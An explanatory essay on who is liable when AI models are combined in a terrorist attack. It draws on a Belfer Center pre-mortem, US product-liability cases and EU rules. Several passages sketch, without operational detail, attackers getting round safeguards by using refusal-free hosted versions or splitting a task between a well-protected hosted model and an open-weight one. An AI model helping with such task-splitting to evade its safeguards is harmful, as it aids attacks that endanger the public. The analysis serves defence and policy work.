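A major attack would probably need several of these defences to fail. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major terrorist attack that uses AI. In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has gone wrong and work out the likely causes in advance. The study makes nine falsifiable predictions and describes two hypothetical attacks.

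Casper, one of its authors, says in an interview (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*) that a major attack means one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

Suppose a developer publishes a capable model after testing it in isolation. A distributor hosts a version without refusals that anyone can find by searching. A government has postponed a rule that would make DNA suppliers screen their orders. An attacker uses the model with a design tool and buys what the design requires. The attack might have failed if the developer, the distributor or the government had acted differently, yet each could say its decision was reasonable given what it expected the others to do.

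Casper's prediction about the type of model could mislead investigators in a case like this. An attacker might use a well-protected hosted model for the difficult part of an attack and an open-weight model for the rest. The attack would confirm the prediction because it involved an open-weight model, but an investigator who looked no further would miss the hosted model's contribution.

Other researchers expect less dramatic change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) notes that many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and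 easy to adapt. If that pattern holds, most terrorists won't bother with complicated combinations of models. But combining models may become cheap and easy, because agents can now divide a task and pass the parts to different models automatically.

These disagreements affect how much to spend on each defence. DNA screening and software repairs are worth funding even if the sceptics are right, because they also protect against accidents and attackers who don't use AI.

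### Who should answer for the harm?

The attacker is responsible first, but may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor call the question of who else is responsible "extremely messy". They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, because developers profit from the good ones, but they also think the law has no tool to enforce this. They mention the principle of the least-cost avoider, which puts responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. When harm comes from combining models, that party might change from month to month, for example from a model's host to a DNA supplier.

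American product liability law has rules for dangerous products made from several companies' parts, but it isn't settled whether they apply to AI, because courts haven't agreed on whether a model counts as a product. The laws on AI releases don't settle the question either. For example, California's exclusion for harm to which a model didn't materially contribute is part of a definition of the risks developers must report.

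#### The component-parts doctrine

Under the component-parts doctrine, a company that sells a part is generally not liable for harm caused by a dangerous product that someone else makes with it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives two exceptions. The seller is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

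Courts applied the doctrine to jaw implants in the 1990s. DuPont had sold Teflon to Vitek, which used it in implants that broke down in patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. An appeals court ruled for DuPont, because Teflon was a safe material with many uses and DuPont hadn't designed the implants. If suppliers had to investigate every product their customers made, they might stop selling to makers of medical devices.

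A frontier model that correctly answers a harmless question is like the Teflon. It isn't defective just because someone used the answer in an attack, and its developer took no part in combining it with another model. The developer might be liable, however, if its engineers helped a customer connect the model to a design tool and left out a basic safeguard, or if the model's own safeguards were so poor that it was defective by itself.

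#### The duty to warn in DeVries

In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a harder case, in which the manufacturers knew what their customer would add. Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries had worked on Navy ships with equipment such as pumps and turbines, which needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to run properly. The manufacturers delivered much of this equipment without asbestos, and the Navy added it later. Both men developed cancer. The Navy was immune from suit and the companies that made the asbestos were mostly bankrupt, so the men and their wives sued the equipment manufacturers.

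The manufacturers argued that they should answer only for what they had made themselves. The families wanted a duty to warn whenever a manufacturer could foresee that someone would use its product with a dangerous part. By six votes to three, the justices rejected both positions. People can foreseeably use most products with many others, they reasoned, so a rule based on foreseeability alone would require too many warnings. They decided that a manufacturer has a duty to warn when:

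1. its product requires the other part;
2. it knows, or has reason to know, that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses;
3. it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

A product requires a part if, for instance, the manufacturer tells customers to add it or the product would be useless without it.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who dissented, thought the company that makes the dangerous part is in the best position to warn about it. He asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn people about processed meat.

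The table applies the three conditions to invented AI cases.

| Case | Requires the other part? | Likely to be dangerous in its intended use? | Users unaware? | Duty to warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses a frontier model with an open-weight one | No, it works alone | No | No, the attacker wants the danger | No |
| Agent software needs another company's model, and the two together often leak customers' files | Yes | Yes, if the maker knows about the leaks | Yes | Probably |
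| A protein design tool comes with instructions to run it through a general model | Yes | Not in ordinary research | Partly | Probably not |

DeVries therefore fits accidents much better than attacks. The agent company in the second row sells a product that can't work without the other model, and its customers would want to know about the leaks. A warning is useless against someone who combines models to cause harm. The other developer, the tool's provider or the DNA supplier needs the warning, but the duty in DeVries is owed to the product's users.

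*DeVries* also applies only to maritime law, which has traditionally been especially protective of sailors, and states have their own rules. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), a similar asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. Several leading AI developers are based in California, so these exceptions may matter more than *DeVries*. A victim could argue that a frontier model which did the difficult part of an attack contributed substantially, and the developer would reply that the model's answers were harmless.

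European law leaves more room for such claims. Under a 2024 European Union directive, software counts as a product, and victims don't have to prove that its maker was careless. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how other products that people can be expected to use with it could foreseeably affect it. The rules cover products put on the market after December 9, 2026. They exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a model that a university publishes could be exempt.

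#### Liability after a warning

None of these rules would make a developer pay for harm from a combination it couldn't have foreseen, which seems fair. But a developer has a much weaker excuse once someone has told it about the danger. Suppose a researcher shows a company in March that its hosted model is dangerous when combined with a new design tool. The company could limit one function but does nothing, and in May an attacker uses the combination. By then the harm was foreseeable and easy to prevent.

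The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict the copies people already have, but it could warn the tool's provider and stop distributing the model. It should be liable only for failing to do what was still possible.

A serious drawback of a rule based on knowledge is that developers could protect themselves by not looking for dangerous combinations. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this incentive. Lawmakers could counter it by requiring developers to test again after significant releases by others and to accept reports from independent testers. A developer that skipped the tests would then be liable for harm from any dangerous combination the tests would have revealed.
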